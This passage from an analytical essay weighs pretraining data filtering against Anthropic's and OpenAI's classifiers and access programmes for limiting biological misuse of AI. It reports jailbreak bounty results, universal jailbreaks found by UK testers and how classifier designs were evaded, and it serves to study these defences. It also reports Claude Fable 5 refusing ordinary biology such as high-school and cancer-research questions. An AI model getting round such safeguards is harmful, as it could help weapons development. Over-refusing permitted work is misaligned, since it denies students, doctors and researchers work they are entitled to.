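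Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, as in other experiments on model size. Aggressive filtering also became more practical, because larger models learn more from each example and can pick up the wanted subjects from the remaining text. But the most aggressive filters still lowered performance in everything. Rathi and Radford also warn that filtering might start to work less well as models grow, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a search result.

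This may apply less well to weapons, because dangerous virology is probably harder to separate from other virology than medicine is from biology. Medicine is a very large subject with its own vocabulary of diagnoses, doses and treatments, whereas the dangerous parts of virology use the same words as the rest. Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels and found that even a small increase made the filter much less effective. They admit that filtering is "hard to get right" for dual-use information, but still consider it safer than relying on safeguards added after pretraining.

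Filtering can also make it harder to control what a model refuses. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Users of a crudely filtered model could therefore lose more than the removed knowledge. Even with the better filters, models that could recognise medical text had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. It might be hard to teach such a model to refuse the dangerous questions within a removed subject and answer the rest.

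Glarou and Jaggi pushed models away from medicine during training. Applying the push only to medical words harmed the models' knowledge of biology less than applying it to whole medical documents, but it also made the models easier to retrain in medicine. A developer that wants to preserve neighbouring science may have to accept that the removed knowledge is easier to restore.

Filtering can also remove knowledge that poses little danger, as Maiwald and colleagues found when they removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models. The models kept almost all their knowledge of other proteins, so the filter was very precise by the usual measure. But in the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in predicting viral sequences. Tests of how well the model predicts the effects of mutations showed almost no loss for at least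 two other viral families. Models tended to lose most where they had been best, which is not necessarily where the danger is greatest. This filter would make a model much less useful to an HIV researcher, and much of that loss would do little to improve safety.

Some developers have accepted losses of this kind. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, an open model for genomes, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the open version of the protein model ESM3 leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Anyone can download these specialised models, so their developers couldn't rely on classifiers. A general-purpose chatbot has many more users with innocent reasons to ask about viruses.

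### The questions that classifiers block

A classifier leaves the knowledge in the model, but a scientist it blocks is not much better off than if the knowledge had been removed. Few scientists had this problem with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because its deployment measures were "narrowly focused" on certain tasks (Anthropic, 2025). Broadly filtering the training data would have deprived them of much more, so the loss of science was then a good reason to prefer classifiers. OpenAI was more restrictive, and concedes in its *Life science research special access program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

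The comparison changed in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. It therefore set the classifiers to block almost all biology questions and pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but argued that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers.

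NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) includes some of the complaints. Derya Unutmaz, a doctor, posted a screenshot in which Fable 5 apparently refused to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Another user got a basic answer about mitochondria and a notice that the safeguards had flagged the message and were "intentionally broad right now". In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist argued that safeguards like those at launch would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and that a user's history of interest in biology might be enough to trigger them. The post is a polemic, and people who post screenshots aren't a fair sample of users, but Anthropic's own account of the launch confirms that the blocks were broad.

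An anonymous tester asked Fable 5 120 ordinary exam questions from MMLU, apparently before Anthropic narrowed what its classifier blocks. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. The test was small and informal, but researchers use the same benchmark to measure how much legitimate knowledge filtering removes. No published filtering experiment on a language model has come close to removing all of high-school biology.

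The blocks were so broad because Anthropic had added what it calls a safety margin. The classifier was meant to stop not only clearly harmful and dual-use requests but also some that were very likely innocent, in case it misjudged some. A data filter requires the same choice of cut-off, but Anthropic could move the classifier's cut-off after launch. It rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it, and announced on 7 August that in its own tests the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model had fallen by about 85%.

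Blocked questions also went to a fallback model, which by August was Claude Opus 5, so users lost only the difference between two strong models. They could usually tell that something had happened, whereas a filtered model may just give a bad answer. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another wrote that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. A frontier model with a gap in its virology might make mistakes that are much harder to spot, and a researcher would see no warning to check for them.

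The improvement in August mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Wei had objected to broad filtering for the sake of researchers in these fields. Anthropic itself could still use its models for this work. *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results in protein design and analytical chemistry from a combination of Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models, while noting that the company's most capable model blocked life-science research for others.

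The argument that filtering harms science too much is therefore weaker for Fable 5 than for Opus 4. If the public model won't do professional virology anyway, leaving the knowledge in helps science only as far as Anthropic narrows the blocks or lets scientists past them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a biology access programme, developed with the US government, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, but had not yet opened enrolment to scientists. The restrictions on everyone else stayed in place. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, quotes Anthropic as applying "the same expanded safeguards" to the dual-use research capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 as to its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life-science researchers can now apply for the advanced capabilities. How much science the classifiers save depends on how many of these researchers Anthropic accepts.

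## What does it cost to train a second model for vetted scientists?

Anthropic objected that filtering gives every user the same model, so a company would have to train two models to offer vetted virologists more than it offers the public. Anthropic called the cost prohibitive but didn't give a figure.

"Retraining" here can mean filtering the data before a training run the developer had already planned, repeating a run because the filter turned out to be wrong, or keeping two models, one for the public and one for vetted biologists. Filtering before a planned run costs little, but repeating a run or keeping a second model can take a lot of extra training.

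### The price of a training run

Researchers estimate the computing for a training run with a simple formula:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), D is the number of tokens in the training text, and C is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to change the weights.

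A model with 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of text, which is close to the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models, therefore takes

6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 1.8 × 10²² FLOP.

A commenter on an online forum put the price of such a run at about $20,000. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 28,000 times as much as that run. At the same price per operation, training Grok 4 would cost roughly $550 million.

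This figure is only an illustration, scaled up from one commenter's price for a small run. It leaves out staff, failed attempts and the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that owns its chips may also have different costs from one that rents them. But even half this amount would be a major expense.

Cost is a poor reason not to filter data before a planned run, because filtering adds very little to this bill. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. That share should shrink for bigger models, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computing needed for training also grows with the size of the model. The developer would want to test its filters on small models first, as Anthropic's researchers did. A hundred trial runs at $20,000 each would cost $2 million, less than 0.5% of the cost of the illustrative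 frontier run.

Repeating a run is much more expensive. A developer might filter its data, train a frontier model, and find in testing that the model may still be over the threshold. To use a stricter filter, it would have to restart pretraining and redo the later stages of training, for roughly the full $550 million. The repeat would also tie up computers that the developer wanted for its next model.

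A bad filter would seldom force the developer to pay for a second full training run, though. If the filter removed too little, the developer can guard the model with classifiers, as it would have done without a filter. If it removed too much biology, the developer can train the model further on some of the missing documents. In experiments, a modest amount of training restored filtered knowledge. That is a concern if the weights are stolen, but it should also help a developer undo its own filter.

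Anthropic objected to the continuing cost of two models. If each version is trained from scratch, the developer pays for two frontier training runs in every generation, and more for each additional version. The developer also has to keep every version running, which is wasteful when, as *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* points out, some get little use.

### One model with different rules

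With access controls, the developer doesn't need to train a second model. It trains one model, leaves the biological knowledge in, and decides which customers the classifiers should block. Admitting another laboratory takes staff time but no further model training.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it offered exemptions to vetted organisations with which it already had a relationship. Anthropic added in its more detailed safeguards report that it pays outside firms to watch for trade in these organisations' API keys, the credentials that software uses to access the model.

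Exempting a vetted virologist from the classifier can't undo the model's refusal training, which is part of its weights, so the model might still refuse the virologist's requests. To change that, the developer has to train a different version, though it can start from the finished model.

This matters more for OpenAI, which trained its public models to answer dual-use questions in general terms. In June 2025, OpenAI said it was working on rules for giving vetted institutions "maximally helpful models" to develop diagnostics, medical countermeasures and new testing methods. Its special access programme for the life sciences admitted selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company. OpenAI promised them "a less restricted version of our services", which could mean the same model with fewer blocks or a separate model, and by 2026 it was offering both.

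### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the customers OpenAI was working with. At first, only qualified business customers in the United States could apply for access. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment.

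GPT-Rosalind is a second set of weights. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the version released in June, says OpenAI trained the model incrementally from GPT-5.5, its flagship at the time, on additional life-science data. OpenAI also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

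OpenAI controls this model mainly by deciding who may use it, and doesn't block its answers in real time. Its staff review each applicant's mission, intended use, governance and ability to control access, and it runs business verification and compliance checks on applicants outside government. Approved customers must give access only to people who need it and guard against misuse by their staff. OpenAI uses automated classifiers to detect signs of trouble, with specialist review in some high-risk cases, and can ask the customer for information, narrow its access or end it.

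OpenAI hasn't published how much computing the extra training took, but it avoided a second pretraining run by building on GPT-5.5. It evidently considers a separate model for vetted biologists worth maintaining, since in September 2026 it ended the research preview and announced that it would charge customers published prices from October.

GPT-5.5 already knew a great deal of biology, so Rosalind doesn't show that the same approach would work with a filtered public model. OpenAI treats both models as High in biological and chemical capability. On questions about mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, Rosalind scored 53.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 44.1%. On virology troubleshooting, Rosalind scored slightly lower, 51.2% against 53.7%, which OpenAI attributes to not training it specifically on virology. Vetted virologists probably benefit mainly because Rosalind answers questions that GPT-5.5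 would refuse or answer vaguely. If OpenAI had filtered virology out of GPT-5.5, it would also have had to teach Rosalind the subject, which might have required much more training.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two Rosalind tiers. Discovery, for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, uses the existing 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research, for frontier biology, requires separate approval and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI's closest equivalent to Anthropic's exemptions is *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, through which organisations that don't need a specialised model can apply to use the company's mainline models for legitimate biology.

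These programmes spare the developer a training run but require paperwork from scientists. At an American university without an OpenAI enterprise agreement, the head of a laboratory has to apply, and approval covers only that laboratory. Users can't build the model into a product for outsiders. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a separate route for government scientists, but excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. A researcher with no institution has no obvious way to apply for Rosalind.

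### Teaching the withheld biology to a second branch

A developer can also keep two versions of a model without paying for two pretraining runs. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher who questioned Jerry Wei's account online suggested pretraining one model on filtered data and then splitting it into two branches. The developer would train the public branch as usual to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. He guessed that this branch would suit more than 99% of users and might be useful up to the first year of a PhD. The developer would train the other branch on the withheld documents, and perhaps other sensitive material, before giving it the same final training. Biologists would have to register to use it.

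The extra pretraining depends on how much text the filter withheld. Let f be the withheld text as a share of the original training text, and let r be the amount of ordinary text that the developer mixes in for each unit of withheld text, so that the model doesn't lose what it already knew. Then

extra computing ≈ f × (1 + r) × C

where C is the computing for the original run. If the filter withheld 1% of the text and the developer mixed in four times as much ordinary text, the second branch would need about 5% more computing, or some $28 million on top of the illustrative $550 million. If the filter withheld 9%, roughly the share that the strong filter removed in *Deep Ignorance*, the extra would be 45%, or about $250 million. The second branch would also need its own finishing stages and safety tests, which this sum leaves out.

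The cost therefore depends partly on whether Wei is right that an effective filter would have to remove a very broad set of biology and chemistry. If he is, the scientists' branch could cost almost half as much as the original run. With a narrower filter, the branch would be quite affordable for a frontier company.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports a test of branching on models with 800 million parameters. The researchers trained a base model on ordinary text, then trained four copies of it, each on a different specialised subject mixed with ordinary text. They reduced the base model's training so that the base and its branches together used no more computing than one normal run. The branches did about as well as models trained separately from scratch on filtered data, which together took five times as much computing.

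Full branching still requires the developer to run several large models. The researchers therefore also tried low-rank adapters, small sets of additional weights that sit on top of a fixed base model. This approach needs only one copy of the base model, and it performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. It may work less well when there is a lot to learn, because an adapter has limited capacity, and the researchers acknowledge that their small, specialised datasets suited it.

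Anthropic's public description of this research omits branching, and judging by the paper's evidence, Anthropic's objection about cost is too strong. Two full training runs are the most expensive way to get two versions, and the researchers found cheaper methods that worked about as well, at least in small models. Nobody has published a comparable test at frontier scale.

### Knowledge in removable modules

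The paper's main proposal is gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that AE Studio, a software company, developed with researchers at Anthropic and published in July 2026. A model developer using it trains one model on all the data and tries to collect the knowledge of each dangerous subject in a separate part of the weights that can be switched off later.

Researchers had tried parts of this before. In 2022, DEMix gave each kind of text its own module of equal size. There was no large shared module, so each one had to relearn basic language, and the small subjects did badly. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud of Anthropic and others introduced in 2024, controls which weights learn from which data. Anthropic had also reported confining dual-use knowledge to a removable slice of a model's weights. GRAM combines subject modules with a large shared core and controls the learning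 in both.

Language models consist of many layers, and each layer includes a block of artificial neurons that does much of the processing. GRAM works as follows:

1. The developer sorts the training text into ordinary text and a few dual-use subjects. The researchers used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code.
2. In every layer, it adds a small module for each subject beside the main block. Each module had about 49 million parameters in the 800-million-parameter model, so the four together made the model about a quarter larger.
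3. On ordinary text, the shared weights learn as usual. Some of the time (20% in this experiment) a random module is also active and learns too, so that the shared weights get used to working both with and without the modules.
4. On virology text, the shared weights and the virology module both help to make the prediction. The module always learns from the result, but the shared weights learn from it only some of the time.
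5. After training, the developer switches each module on or off. With four modules there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so a vetted virology laboratory could have virology without cybersecurity.

For each layer, the output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m₅E₅(h_in)

where h_in is what enters the layer, E₁ is the main block, E₂ to E₅ are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

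In the fourth step of the 800-million-parameter experiment, the general weights still learned from about half of the dual-use text, although Anthropic's summary describes them as frozen while the model trains on it. Letting these weights learn improves the model's knowledge of the subject, but more of that knowledge remains after the developer removes the module. A developer mainly worried about weapons could freeze the general weights more often and accept a weaker virology version.

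### How well GRAM works

The researchers scored each model by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in its training. A score of 0.6 means the model predicted the same text as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training, and a score of 1 means it did as well as the fully trained ordinary model. They first tested GRAM on two million synthetic children's stories, sorted by topic, and treated four of the topics, including alien encounters, as if they were dangerous.

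| Method | Ordinary topics | Special topics kept | Special topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branching with full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Branching with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

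GRAM came very close to separate filtering on every measure. A model can score 0.77 on removed topics with little knowledge of them, because predicting a story about aliens mostly takes ordinary English, which the model learns from the other stories. Unlearning left more knowledge of the removed topics in the model, and a little retraining restored nearly everything. Branching removed more than GRAM did but did somewhat worse on the ordinary topics.

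In the 800-million-parameter test with real papers and code, GRAM again roughly matched filtering, using the same amount of computing as a single ordinary training run. To test whether the removal lasted against an attacker with little data, the researchers trained the models on about half a million tokens from each missing subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. The researchers expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the subject, as with any filtered model.

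The researchers measured five of the 16 module combinations in most detail, those with no module or one module on. They also tested the model with all four on, and it kept its performance even though it had never trained in that state. Adapters generally got worse when combined, so GRAM has an advantage for a customer who needs several restricted subjects at once.

GRAM also handled missing labels much better, which could matter more in practice because labelling is one of the hardest parts of filtering. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, filtering and adapters had to treat the rest as ordinary text. Much of the specialised text therefore trained the shared weights, and both methods scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. GRAM trains every module on unlabelled text. The researchers think a module already specialised in virology absorbs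 most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers, but they haven't tested this directly.

GRAM could also make an overly broad filter easier to correct. If a developer sends too much harmless biology to the virology module, it can switch the module back on for users who need that knowledge. With ordinary filtering, the developer would have to train the model further. But GRAM wouldn't help a developer that discovered a new dangerous subject after pretraining, because that knowledge would already be spread through the shared weights.

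GRAM's results were close to filtering's at all seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both methods had a stronger effect in larger models. The researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and the virology score at 5 billion parameters was oddly high, which they attributed to their training settings. By the formula above, the largest run took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/170,000 of the estimate for Grok 4.

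All these scores measure how well a model predicts text, so they don't show whether removing a module would stop the model from guiding a novice through laboratory work. The researchers also don't know whether later stages of training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. They warn that GRAM would add complexity to training that a frontier company might prefer to avoid. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

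With GRAM, a developer doesn't have to train a separate model for each group of users, but it still has to decide what belongs in the virology module. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. If troubleshooting a failed cell culture is one of them, the developer must either leave it in the public model or take it away from every biologist who hasn't applied for access.

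## How well do classifiers hold, and how fast can they be changed after launch?

Jerry Wei claimed that classifiers defend well against misuse and that Anthropic can update them easily when someone finds a new jailbreak. Published measurements exist for both claims, whereas he offered none for his claims about filtering. But most of the measurements are Anthropic's own, and Wei is a joint first author of the two main papers, so results from testers outside the company are especially valuable. The UK government's testers have broken every system they tested, although the best-defended ones now take them hours instead of minutes.

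### From written rules to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced Anthropic's method, which uses a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. The constitution for chemical weapons treats explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines as harmless, and acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. The researchers found that the harmless categories were essential to keep the classifiers from blocking too much.

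A version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests writes questions in every category and answers them, and another model filters out any remaining refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model generate new attacks, and they add harmless questions from contractors.

They use all this to fine-tune two language models. One screens the user's question. The other has a harder job, because the user sees the answer appear word by word, and a classifier that waited for the end would be too late. After every token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a cut-off, the system stops the answer there. Training minimises

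L = λ·L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

where pₜ is the estimate after t tokens, and y is 1 if the complete answer was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the truth. L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, with weight λ, and helps to keep the classifier from fitting its examples too closely. Since the sum covers every point in the answer, the training favours a classifier that recognises early where an answer is heading.

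To block something new, Anthropic edits the list, generates new examples and trains the classifiers again. It doesn't have to touch the main model.

### Three thousand hours of attacks

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 of them actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

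An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. None of the 113 reports that attackers submitted reached that standard on all ten questions, and nine reached it on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report met this stricter standard on more than five questions. One report seemed to get all ten, but only because a programming fault let part of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues reasonably don't count this against the classifier, though a real attacker could benefit from either kind of failure.

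The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial chatbot. A classifier that blocks nearly half of all traffic will also stop many attacks simply because it refuses so much.

The researchers then built a more practical version with a smaller model, additional harmless examples and new cut-offs. It covered only chemical weapons, and they tested it with machine-generated attacks instead of human attackers. According to Anthropic, 86% of the 10,000 attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to answer users rose by 23.7%.

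The 0.38-point increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. It is also an average over everything people ask Claude, most of which has nothing to do with chemistry, and the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. When the researchers applied the same improvements to the full CBRN constitution, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic. That is probably a better estimate of the refusal rate that came with protection against several kinds of weapon at the time.

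The best evidence that the classifiers prevented most of the harmful answers comes from a comparison on a sample of the attackers' prompts. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, a low figure because attackers often changed the question to get it through. Refusal training reduced the rate only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

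Sharma and colleagues also tried to relate these results to real-world risk. They imagined a project with N steps in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate their most successful attacker achieved, and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is then 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They call the model illustrative, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. A jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next, and with a truly universal jailbreak the chance of getting every answer would barely fall as N grew.

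### Four people out of 339

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried, and 339 got past the first question. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. It judged that one had clearly found a universal jailbreak, another had found a borderline case, and the other two had not found one.

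The four spent an estimated average of 50 hours, and none spent less than 33. Anthropic regards this as evidence that such jailbreaks require a lot of skilled work. Even after seven questions, the eighth took at least three more hours.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough, whereas an attacker with no expertise would have to find out in a laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have repaired them. Both points are fair, but 50 hours is short compared with the weeks or months that Anthropic expects a weapons project to take, and if one person publishes a method that works, others don't have to spend that time.

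Anthropic also argues that the successful jailbreaks made the model's answers worse. It scored answers by the number of important details they contained. The average scores for the eight questions add up to 38.7 points for the jailbreaks and about 56 for an unguarded model, so the jailbreaks recovered roughly 70% of the detail. Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as "consistently much higher", but on the second question the jailbreaks averaged 4.8 and the unguarded model 4.4. Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on once they had passed a question, so these scores are closer to a minimum for what a jailbreak can extract.

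### The evidence at the launch of Claude Opus 4

The classifiers that Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were smaller than the ones people had attacked in the challenge, and Anthropic had set a lower target for false positives. It warned that both changes might make the classifiers easier to get past. It also warned that attackers would get better at evading them, since few systems had used classifiers until then.

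It therefore ran new tests on the candidates for release. It disguised 25 harmful biology questions with various known jailbreaks to make about 10,000 prompts, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of these prompts or the answers to them. It also replayed successful attacks from an early round of red-teaming. The older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, caught 93.1% of the replayed attacks, and the new one caught 98.3%. The share getting through fell from 6.9% to 1.7%.

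These are good results against attacks that already existed. They are much weaker evidence of how well classifiers hold against someone who tries something else after an attempt fails and needs to find only one method that works.

Anthropic also tested its classifiers on WMDP, the benchmark that researchers use to test filtering, and they blocked 64.6% of the questions or answers. The filter in Anthropic's own pretraining experiment removed the answers to roughly 4% of questions. The two numbers measure different things, since a jailbreak can recover what a classifier blocks, but the classifiers withheld far more from someone without a jailbreak. They also withheld a good deal that was probably safe to share, because WMDP excludes the most dangerous material by design.

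Anthropic tested whether a real jailbreak by an expert would help novices plan how to acquire an infectious virus. It recruited 24 people with science or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied the jailbreak whenever the model refused. The people using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the others. Those with the jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, even though Anthropic allowed them a third day because of technical problems.

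This test comes much closer to the real worry than counting details in answers. It suggests that a jailbreak can defeat the classifiers and still leave a novice with little useful help. But with eight people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic also warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model as much.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, often in partnership with their developers. It found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

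In a test for biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to break one leading system, using a weakness that was already public. For another system, released six months later, the expert had to invent a new universal jailbreak, which took over seven hours. The institute doesn't name either system, but it credits the general progress to measures including Anthropic's classifiers, better refusal training at OpenAI, and faster repair of jailbreaks.

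More capable models don't seem to be better protected just because they are more capable. Across the systems in one public competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences and where it uses them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives typical jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies works at the institute, so these figures aren't independent confirmation, but they fit with companies having built their strongest classifiers for biology.

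The institute disagrees with Anthropic about how much jailbreaks reduce the accuracy of a model's answers. It reports that its jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic's evidence comes largely from people who stopped once they reached a pass mark, and from one jailbreak in one trial of novices, whereas the institute's experts kept going until they had a strong attack. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a jailbreak will make the answers much less accurate. However, the institute cautions that a novice may be unable to use the answer even when a model complies with a harmful request, and it expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack that strong.

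OpenAI's biology monitor also works in two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on the next generation of classifiers, quotes an OpenAI document that describes the first stage as a fast model that only determines whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a second check follows that uses more computing power. The first stage has the easier job because it doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions, but the second has to separate dangerous questions from legitimate biology. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, which gives no reason to think that any company's design is immune.

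In July 2026, researchers at the technology company Cisco found that no major chatbot they tested was fully resistant to questions about biological weapons, with attempts succeeding up to 88% of the time (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). These rates reflect the combined effect of a chatbot's classifiers and its refusal training, so they don't measure how well the classifiers hold on their own. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, concludes in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that developers should assume people will find a way around any single safeguard, even on closed models.

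### The 2026 classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues first attacked their own older system and found that its two classifiers missed some harmful exchanges because each checked only part of the conversation. They replaced them with a single "exchange" classifier that evaluates the question and answer together. It was more robust but needed 50% more computing, so they added an initial screen that used less computing and sent only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier.

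In the final version the screen is a probe, the kind of internal detector that Google DeepMind's researchers had recommended in 2025. On a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines two scores:

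z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. But a probe reads the activity of one particular model, so Anthropic has to train another when it releases a new model, though it can reuse the training examples.

Red-teamers tried to get four versions of the guarded model to answer eight CBRN questions. The researchers counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it led the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

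| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing, older system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

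Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the last version and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at that level of detail. They had found four such jailbreaks against the older pair, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

The trend is encouraging, but it is based on few vulnerabilities. If the last version had been as weak as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Assuming they were independent random events, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between rounds. The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak against the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak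 therefore doesn't show that none exists.

The improvement in computing is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports extra computing of about 1%, against 23.7% for the first generation. Computing had been a real argument for filtering, which took less than 1% as much as training in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. Filtering also happens only once, while classifiers run every time someone uses the model. That difference hardly matters now that classifiers add only about 1%.

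Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the earlier study, which used a different sample of traffic and classifiers for chemical weapons only. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older pair of classifiers, the rate was 0.073%, which makes the fall about a third. The final version also refused slightly more harmless queries than the two versions before it. Any of these rates would be hard for an ordinary user to notice, but a working biologist might, because the probe was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests.

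The 0.05% rate also didn't carry over to Anthropic's most capable public model. The researchers measured it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a trial that ran alongside normal use. Six months later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology. Classifier technology had become more precise in the meantime, but Anthropic considered the new model dangerous enough to accept far more mistaken blocks.

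### How fast Anthropic can repair a classifier

If jailbreaks keep appearing, a classifier's value depends on how quickly its developer can repair it. Anthropic tested such repairs before launching Opus 4, using about 16,000 prompts from the first red-teaming exercise. It divided the prompts by date and treated the earlier half as newly reported jailbreaks. A language model wrote variations on them, and the company trained a new classifier on the results, then tested it on the later half.

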